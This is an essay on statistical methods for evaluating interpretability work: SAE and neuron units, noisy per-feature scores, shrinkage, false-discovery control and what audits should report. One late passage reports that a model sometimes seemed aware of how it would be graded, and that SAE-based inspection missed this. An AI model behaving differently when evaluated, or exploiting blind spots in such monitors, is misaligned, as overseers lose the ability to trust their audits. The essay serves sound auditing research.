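It is unclear whether this division ever stops. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tested networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty but kept growing at every size with a weak one. The right settings can therefore give a stable count in a tiny network, but nobody knows the correct number for a large language model. Developers often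 compromise. *Med-SegLens* (2026) tried three dictionary sizes on a model for medical images and chose the middle one, because the smallest gave broad features and the largest had many fragmented or dead ones.

### Counting features by how much they are used

The obvious counterpart to weighting districts by population is to weight features by activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

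$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

A study of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features found that, in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant features were also harder to interpret and more often redundant, but they barely affect an average that counts every feature once. If ten features out of 16,000 scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the ordinary mean would be 0.9994. If those ten supplied 7.8% of the activation, the mean weighted by activation would be about 0.92.

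Weighting features by their share of activations can reverse the answer to whether transcoder features are mostly copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of the activations.

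Weighting features by activity suits someone tracing what produced a typical output, but not an auditor looking for a rare danger. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would count for even less than it does in the ordinary mean.

### The dispute over neurons

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in that study of a small model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability. The same year, Bills and colleagues found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Three publications in late 2026 reported far more favourable results, but they counted different things.

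| Source | Unit | Sample | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | One sign of a neuron | Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B | Each sign counts once | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | One neuron | Neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A neuron's roles count by their causal effect | Most have one role or one dominant role |
| Shone and Dunlap | One contribution by one neuron | Sampled cases from language models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Each case counts once | About 1% or fewer combine two unrelated concepts |

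Cammarata's 90% is a share of signs, not neurons. If 10% of signs lack a single main job, those signs could belong to anywhere from 10% to 20% of neurons. If the two signs of every neuron had different jobs, the estimate could be correct even though no neuron had only one job.

The score also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. The score also depends on whether weak activations count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some signs do not have one main job. Cammarata classifies about 7% of all signs as having two related jobs and 2–4% as not yet understood. In small samples limited to strong activations, about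 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against treating any of these figures as precise.

Tigges and colleagues give the best evidence for concentrating on strong activations. On each token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by their causes and effects. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated it, although comparing against random text made the test easier. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating it.

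Even so, weighting roles by their effect can hide a rare role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a role involving tornadoes. The main role may account for nearly all of the neuron's effect on the model, but someone using the neuron to detect mentions of Colorado would still get false alarms from tornadoes.

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in their examples adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron cover two unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

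Their figure also counts only concepts that a neuron adds *at the same time*. A neuron that adds one concept in legal documents and an unrelated one in recipes would never count as an exception, though Cammarata could count it as having two functions. The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons. If researchers sampled 100 cases from each of 100 neurons and found 100 mixed cases, all of them could have come from one neuron, or one could have come from each.

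These results have not settled the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still treats neurons as often polysemantic and prefers features. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that the Goodfire work is careful but asks what texts it used, and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The request is reasonable because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset.

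### Fewer neurons or more

Another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested how ablation results change with model size. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, showed the same pattern.

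| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In larger models, a smaller percentage of neurons affects each token, but a person trying to account for all of those effects has more neurons to examine.

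The percentage for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also depends on which neurons are counted in the total. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and one shared expert runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert intact. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

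The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model from the Goodfire paper, where routing depends less on the token.

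The tests by inneratom-ai measured sparsity, so they don't refute Cammarata's 90% claim, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. A model could need 286,000 neurons on every token even if each one had a single clear function.

### A hundred thousand exceptions

The Gemma figures imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so a model with a million neurons is not unusual. If 90% of a million neurons had one main job, 100,000 would be exceptions. If the 90% applies to signs, as Cammarata intended, there are two million signs and 200,000 exceptions. About 140,000 of these would have two related jobs, and roughly 40,000 to 80,000 would be signs nobody yet understands.

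Shone and Dunlap's lower rate of 1% can also leave many exceptions. If it held for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs, there would be 2,860 mixed contributions on every token.

Suppose 90% of a model's neurons have a single function. An auditor who picked 20 at random would expect two exceptions and have only a 12% chance of picking none. But auditors choose neurons for what the neurons appear to detect, so they need to know whether exceptions are more common among neurons of that kind. From the 90% figure alone, they can't rule out that all 20 are exceptions, or that none are.

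The exceptions may also be concentrated in certain layers. If every layer were the same size and all 100,000 exceptions were in the first fifth of the layers, half the neurons there would be exceptions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found slight evidence of such a pattern, since neuron features are rare in early layers. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, though the training of the transcoders could also be responsible.

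The auditor needs to know what else an exceptional neuron responds to. A "harmful requests" neuron that also responds to chemistry homework would cause constant false alarms in a tutoring service, but the tutors might never notice if it responded to medieval poetry instead.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

The comparison with geography is limited because the people in a census exist however officials draw the boundaries. Researchers don't yet know what the equivalent of a person is in a neural network, or whether there is one. Neurons have the advantage of being fixed parts of the model, but they may not be meaningful units.

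*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A method that looks for neurons will often find some that seem meaningful, even if the model does not organise the behaviour by neurons. The paper recommends also checking the levels above and below the chosen unit. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still read information about a task from the population of cells after excluding every cell that was individually selective for it, which a researcher who studied only the selective cells would have missed.

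The same check would work for a "harmful requests" neuron. A researcher could ablate it and see whether the remaining neurons still carry the information and whether the model still refuses. If both are true, the neuron is at most part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues also advise revisiting the choice of unit later, because an explanation may be stable at one level but not another. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that single SAE features can change between training runs while the subspaces they span stay similar.

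Some tests of this kind support using neurons as the unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, neuron features tended to reappear when training used a new seed, while other features varied more and stayed closer to their random starting values. This suggests that neuron features reflect the model more than they reflect chance in the transcoder's training. MLPs may even have fewer meaningful parts than neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD, another way of decomposing a model, finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

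For narrow concepts, however, neurons did much worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they took the best transcoder feature and the best neuron and checked the text that activated each one most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never was. Yet the neurons had a mean score of 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure of classification.

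## Testing features and circuits one by one

Researchers can score each feature, circuit or other unit separately, but each score then rests on much less data than the average does. A mean over 1,000 features might use 10,000 test texts, with only ten for each feature. With so few texts, some good features will score badly and some bad ones will pass by chance.

### Low scores that come from chance

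Take sensitivity, the share of similar texts that activate a feature. If a feature's true sensitivity is $\theta$ and its tests are independent, the probability that it is active on exactly $x$ of $n$ texts is

$$P(x) = \binom{n}{x}\,\theta^x (1-\theta)^{n-x}.$$

If a feature's true sensitivity is 0.9, the probability that it scores 0.5 or less on ten texts is 0.0016. If its true sensitivity is 0.7, the probability is 0.15. The table applies this calculation to the 1,347 well-described features that Tian and colleagues tested.

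| True sensitivity | Expected scores of 0.5 or less | Expected scores of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 2 | almost none |
| All 0.7 | 202 | 2 |
| Half 1.0, half 0.72 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Observed | 82 | 23 |

The second row is unrealistic, because the mean sensitivity in dictionaries of this size was about 0.86. But the third row has that mean, and it produces almost as many low scores as Tian and colleagues found, although none of its features has a true sensitivity below 0.72. The 82 low scores alone are therefore weak evidence that some features have low true sensitivity, but the 23 scores of 0.2 or less are much harder to attribute to chance.

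These calculations assume that the ten texts are independent, which is doubtful. Tian and colleagues generated all ten in a single request to a language model, because separate requests gave less varied texts. A wrong interpretation of the feature could therefore affect all ten. If the results for texts from one request had a correlation of 0.2, 1,347 features with a true sensitivity of 0.86 would produce about 14 scores of 0.2 or less. With only one request per feature, we can't distinguish this effect from real differences between features, since both spread the scores out. The human ratings of the failed texts suggest that few requests produced bad texts, but a second request for each low-scoring feature would be a better check.

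A confidence interval shows how little ten texts can establish. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated datasets with 3 to 100 results each. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, was too narrow. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did much better:

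$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Texts that activate the feature | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
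| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |

### Retesting the features that fail

The simplest remedy is to test the low-scoring features again on new texts. A researcher could generate 100 texts for each of the 82 features, using ten separate requests. That takes 8,200 texts, fewer than the 13,470 in the first round. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.72 has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring 0.5 or less on 100 independent texts, so nearly all the features that scored low by chance would pass.

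The researcher should judge each feature by its second score alone. The researcher picked these features for their low first scores, so those scores are too low on average. If the intraclass correlation between the two rounds (the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features) is low, the first round was a poor guide to which features were worse.

Retesting only the features that scored low misses those that passed by chance despite low sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.4 has a 17% chance of scoring 0.6 or more on ten texts. Retesting a random sample of the features that passed would show how often this happens. Any feature that an auditor plans to rely on should get the longer test, whatever its first score.

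### Shrinking noisy scores toward the mean

When more testing is impractical, a researcher can combine each feature's score with information about the other features. A sensitivity score of 0.5 is more likely to be an unlucky result from a good feature if most features in the dictionary have high sensitivity than if most have low sensitivity.

The beta-binomial model makes this precise. It assumes that true sensitivities follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger $a+b$ means that the features are more alike. After a feature is active on $x$ of $n$ texts, the best estimate of its sensitivity is

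$$\frac{a + x}{a + b + n} = w\,\frac{x}{n} + (1-w)\,\frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+a+b}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the feature's own score and the group mean, and the feature's own score gets more weight as the number of tests grows.

With $a = 2.7$ and $b = 0.3$, the mean is 0.9. For 1,347 features, this model predicts about 80 scores of 0.5 or less, close to the 82 observed. But it predicts only 13 scores of 0.2 or less, compared with 23 observed, so the fit is rough and understates the number of very bad features. With ten texts, $w$ is 0.77.

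| Texts that activate the feature | Raw score | Shrunken score | Chance that the true sensitivity is 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.21 | 99% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 85% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.98 | under 0.1% |

On this model, about half of the features that score 0.5 or less really have a sensitivity that low.

Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all features by accepting some bias in each one. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use the standard identity

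$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Pulling scores toward the mean adds bias but removes more variance, so total error usually falls. The bias is greatest for the features and circuits furthest from the mean, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. For this reason, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, a 2024 simulation study of clinical trials, separately examines the patient groups whose treatment effect differs from the average.

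A "harmful requests" feature that failed all three of its tests would still get a shrunken score of 0.45, because three results are too few to outweigh the good scores of the other features. With no tests, its score would be the group mean of 0.9, so shrinkage would amount to the same inference from group to individual that it was supposed to improve on.

Shrinking estimates toward a more similar group helps. Herlihy and colleagues estimate an AI system's performance for small groups of people by using information from groups that share an attribute, such as age. Similarly, a researcher could shrink a rare feature's estimated score toward the scores of other rare features in the same layer instead of those of the whole dictionary.

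### Limiting false discoveries

A researcher who tests 1,347 features needs a rule for which low scores to call failures. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a feature's true sensitivity is below 0.7. The feature's p-value is the probability that a feature with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.7 would score as low or lower. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.7, a p-value cutoff of 0.05 would flag about 64 of them by chance.

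The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Here the cutoff becomes 0.00004, and only the eight features that were inactive on all ten texts pass it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that are false alarms. For a limit of 10%, the researcher

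1. sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest,
2. finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.1 \times k/m$, and
3. flags the first $k$ features.

A score of 0.2 has a p-value of 0.00159. The limit for the 23rd feature is $0.1 \times 23/1{,}347 = 0.00171$, so all 23 features with scores of 0.2 or less qualify. A score of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.0106 and would qualify only if at least 143 features scored that low. The procedure therefore flags only these 23 features, and about two of them should be false alarms.

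Neither correction fixes a flawed test. Three of the eight features that pass Bonferroni may have scored zero because their generated texts left no context before the activating word, and a stricter cutoff would not remove them from the list.

Researchers can also use false discovery control to decide which features are related to a task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for features related to positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. The study made a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial variable with similar correlations to the other features but no further connection to the sentiment labels, and gave both the features and the knockoffs to a classifier. If a feature is unrelated to sentiment, its knockoff should seem more important about half the time, so the number of knockoffs that seem clearly more important than their originals indicates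 how many apparent discoveries are false.

With a target rate of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features and concluded that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations, but the method does not support that conclusion. It limits false alarms among the selected features, but a feature can miss the cutoff because its effect is small or it shares information with another feature. The 512 features were also the most active of 32,768, so the study tested less than 2% of the dictionary and excluded most of the rare features.

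A corrected test is also evidence only for the claim it tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select 39 features whose activity was related to how well Gemma-2-9B answered a type of question. When the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the main results, but those results show the same problem across four models. Predictions based on how activity varied with the output got the direction of an ablation's effect right only 17–35% of the time, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in activations. Someone who plans to steer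 with a feature should therefore test the effect of steering with it.

### Comparing with networks that learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, which multiple-testing corrections only partly solve. To address it, the paper proposes running the same analysis on networks with random weights.

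Suppose a researcher scores the trained network and $B$ random ones, and $r$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

The paper applied this to probes trained on BERT's activations. On every layer, the probes classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. But on every layer, they did not do significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of 100 random copies of BERT. The words of a review contain clues to its sentiment, and enough of this information survives random processing for a probe to use it. Beating chance was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

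SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal and randomised versions of the Pythia models and scored the descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped even though their features differed. Features from the randomised networks were mostly active on one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of the trained network were active on a wider range of tokens.

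A description of a random network's feature can still be correct, so comparing a model with random networks matters more for claims that the model learned a concept than for just predicting when a feature will be active.

Testing single features this way requires many random scores. With 100 random networks and one score from each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Among 1,347 features, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% would flag nothing unless at least 134 features reached that minimum. To get more scores, a researcher could pool those of thousands of features from each random network. The researcher would then have to compare features that are active about equally often, since rare and common features may score differently for other reasons.

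The natural way to test a circuit is to compare it with random sets of connections. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and two that programmers had built into small models. The published circuit for completing a sentence with a name was more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so its score is very unlikely to be luck.

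Shi and colleagues also tested connections one at a time. They compared the effect of removing each connection in a circuit with the effect of removing a connection from a randomly added path, which they assumed to be irrelevant. They used the Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for predicting a later year, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. A circuit can therefore pass a test as a whole even when many of its connections contribute almost nothing.

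Another of their tests checks whether the circuit does better than the full model on about half the prompts and worse on the other half. Only the two built-in circuits passed. In one way, this is stricter than comparing averages, because a few large errors can't offset many small ones. But it ignores the size of the errors, so a circuit with faithfulness of 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass because there are too few prompts to detect a difference.

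### How many tests are enough

Good results from small samples leave room for many failures. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. If there are no failures in $n$ independent tests, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For a single feature, $n$ is the number of texts tested. A feature that is active on ten out of ten texts could still be inactive on 26% of all such texts. For a dictionary, $n$ is the number of randomly chosen features that a researcher has tested.

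| Random features tested, none failing | Highest plausible share of failures | Failures in a dictionary of 65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 650 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 190 |

The table assumes that the test always detects a failing feature. If failing features have a true sensitivity of 0.4 and the researcher uses ten texts with a pass mark of 0.6, the test detects only 83% of them. The limit after 300 clean results then rises to about 1.2%, or 780 features.

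Random sampling is inefficient for finding a handful of failures. If ten features in a dictionary of 65,000 are bad, a researcher must test about 16,800 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who cares about 50 particular features should test all 50, which takes far fewer tests and shows directly whether any of them fail.

### Choosing subgroups

Features or prompts may also fail in groups larger than one feature but smaller than the whole dictionary. In a well-studied example from medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random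 one without it.

| X-rays with pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung. A model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The overall score hid this because it mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, because the labels did not record which patients had drains.

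They tried three ways to find such groups. The first was to list the groups in advance and label the test data. For a model that detects hip fractures, sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Results for small groups call for caution. Sensitivity was 95.7% for one type of fracture with only 29 cases, but the difference from the overall figure amounts to less than one extra missed fracture and was not statistically significant.

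Another way is to read the errors and look for a pattern. A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases of pneumothorax noticed that many had no drain, which nobody had thought to label. This works only if the reader recognises the pattern, and a rare group may have too few errors to show one.

They also clustered images by the similarity of the model's activations and compared the clusters with the most and fewest errors. For pneumothorax, drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. Clustering did not work for X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand, where the model was poor at detecting degenerative joint disease. Those cases made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. A model may not separate a group in its activations even when it fails on that group. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*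 (2026), this is because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the activations may not show which variation caused the errors.

Interpretability researchers can list several useful groups in advance.

| Grouping | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How often a feature is active | Rare features that miss many of the texts they should detect |
| Prompt template | A circuit that works when the repeated name comes first and fails when it comes second |
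| Domain | A description that fits web pages but not code |
| Relevance to safety | Failures among the few features an audit depends on |

Choosing safety features by their descriptions is risky, because the descriptions are what the researcher wants to test. The researcher would miss a feature that detects requests for nerve agents but has the description "chemistry terms". The researcher can reduce this risk by also including every feature that is strongly active on a set of known dangerous prompts, whatever its description.

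Groups can also overlap, and a researcher who treats them as independent may attribute poor performance to the wrong one. For this reason, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, considered race, age, breast density and the type of abnormality together. Similarly, if rare features score badly and most of them concern code, a researcher should compare rare and common features within code before concluding that rarity is the cause.

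Searching for groups after seeing the scores creates more false alarms. If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 sound groups, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to fail. The usual safeguard is to find groups in one part of the data and confirm them in another. Guo and colleagues did this for features, choosing them with 7,063 prompts and measuring their effects on 1,755 other prompts.

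### The mean, the low end and the worst case

Researchers can summarise individual scores with statistics other than the mean. Each statistic describes something different, and noise affects each one differently. The last column shows what a researcher would find by testing each feature on ten independent texts if all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.86.

| Summary | Question it answers | Result if every feature is truly 0.86 |
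|---|---|---|
| Mean | How good is a random feature on average? | 0.86 |
| 5th percentile | What score do about 95% of features reach? | 0.7 |
| Share at 0.5 or less | How many features fail? | 0.7% |
| Lowest score | How bad is the worst feature? | Usually 0.4 or lower |

The mean is the only summary that noise leaves unchanged on average, but it says little about failures.

The 5th percentile is a better measure, but it doesn't show failures that affect fewer than 5% of features. If 650 of the 65,000 features in a dictionary (1%) never detected what they should, the 5th percentile could still be excellent.

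The share of features below a threshold counts those 650 features, so it measures most directly how common failure is. But it depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 counts as a failure, just like one at zero, while a feature at 0.51 counts as a success. The share can also be far too high when each feature gets few tests. In the earlier example, about 6% of features scored 0.5 or less, though none truly failed.

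The lowest score is the most sensitive to a single severe failure, but it is also the easiest to misread. It tends to fall as a researcher tests more features, even if their quality stays the same, so a large study can look worse than a small one. For circuits, the most extreme percentage may come from a prompt on which the full model's effect was close to zero. Retesting on new data, or checking a circuit's absolute error, would show whether the worst case is real.

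If an auditor relies on one "harmful requests" feature that scores perfectly on 100 independent texts, the feature could still miss up to 3% of requests like those in the test. That limit does not apply to other kinds of requests.

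## What an interpretability audit should report

An audit usually makes several claims, about a dictionary, a few chosen features and perhaps a circuit. A statistic that supports one claim may provide no evidence for another, so auditors need to state which statistic supports each claim.

### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim | Statistic it needs | Statistic often given instead |
|---|---|---|
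| "This SAE is better than that one" | Difference in means on the same test, with the variation between draws and training seeds | One mean per SAE, sometimes from different papers |
| "Most features are interpretable" | Share of a random sample above a stated threshold, with the evaluated share | Mean explanation score |
| "This feature detects harmful requests" | The feature's own hit rate and false-alarm rate on the text it will monitor | Its description, its top texts or the dictionary's mean |
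| "This circuit explains the behaviour" | Share of prompts on which the circuit gives the model's answer, by template and for the model's errors | Average faithfulness |
| "No feature for this behaviour exists" | Evidence that the search would have found one | A failed search of one SAE |

The texts that activate a feature most strongly are weak evidence for its description, because researchers usually write the description from those same texts. *Case Study*, a review of SAE features published on a website about validity in interpretability, calls this evidence circular. It recommends testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions, which researchers rarely do. Gerasimov and colleagues have since trained 96 SAEs to measure whether features reappear across seeds, which *Case Study* complained nobody had done systematically.

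A monitor's false-alarm rate matters most when the thing it looks for is rare. If a share $p$ of messages is harmful, and the monitor flags a share $s$ of harmful messages and a share $a$ of harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + a(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful. If a feature flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, fewer than one in 100 of its flags will be correct. An explanation score based on equal numbers of active and inactive texts does not reveal this low precision.

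Claims that a feature does not exist are the hardest to support. While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes seemed aware of how it would be graded. Researchers could not measure this with SAEs, but they could with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from two language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it. Simple probes supported the NLA's findings. Anthropic suspects that the SAEs lacked the relevant features or that its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. Either way, an auditor who had only the SAEs might have wrongly concluded that the model had no such awareness.

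Researchers can test a search on concepts they know the model has, for example because they trained it to have them. If the search finds 18 of 20, the 95% interval for the share it misses runs from 3% to 30%. If the search then fails to find another concept of similar difficulty, that is decent evidence that the model lacks it, but far from proof.

### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test for researchers to run before treating a difference in explanation scores as a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing one part of the procedure each time, and calculates two statistics.

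| Statistic | Threshold | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | At least 0.5 | Scores are unreliable across runs |
| Overlap between lists of top features | At least twice chance | The choice of top features is close to random |

The recommended default is to change the random draw of texts, because this change is the easiest to make and often the most damaging. If a metric fails either threshold, comparing papers with it requires caution or a standardised procedure. Passing both thresholds is necessary but does not make the score valid.

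None of their own four metrics meets this standard. With new draws of texts, every metric had an ICC below 0.5 on both models. Half of the eight combinations of metric and model still reached twice the chance overlap, but this threshold is easy to reach. With 239 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives an overlap of about 2.5 times chance, and five shared features give about 16 times chance. The threshold can therefore rule out a completely random selection, but an auditor who plans to use the top ten features needs far more agreement than it requires.

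An ICC of 0.5 is also a low threshold for judging a single feature. At that ICC, half the variance in scores is noise, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A feature that scores 0.80 could plausibly have a long-run average anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98.

A researcher whose metric fails can average each feature's score over more draws. If one draw has an ICC of $r$ and the noise is independent between draws, the mean of $K$ draws has a reliability of

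$$\frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}.$$

Averaging four draws raises an ICC from 0.5 to 0.8. The detection scores on Pythia, with an ICC of 0.18, would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Averaging would not help the simulation scores, because their ICC across draws was about zero.

### What to add to the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields, each covering either a source of variation they studied or the stability of the result. The table below lists those fields and five additions based on the failures in earlier sections.

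| Field | What to report | In the published checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kinds of text | Yes |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and how the researcher chose them | Yes |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw noted as a limitation | Yes |
| Explainer | Model name and version | Yes |
| Stability | ICC, overlap of top features, or both | Yes |
| Scorer | Model name, version and prompt | No |
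| Evaluated share | Features in the dictionary, in the sample and in the average, with reasons for exclusions | No |
| Low end | 5th percentile and share below a stated threshold | No |
| Inactive texts | How the researcher chose them, and whether they include near misses | No |
| Units used | A result and an interval for each feature or circuit the audit relies on | No |

The five published fields omit the scorer, which is surprising because Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work that found it had an effect. They could not measure that effect themselves because they used the same scorer throughout. The fields also omit the share of features evaluated, so a paper could complete all five and still leave out the result for the one feature it recommends as a monitor.

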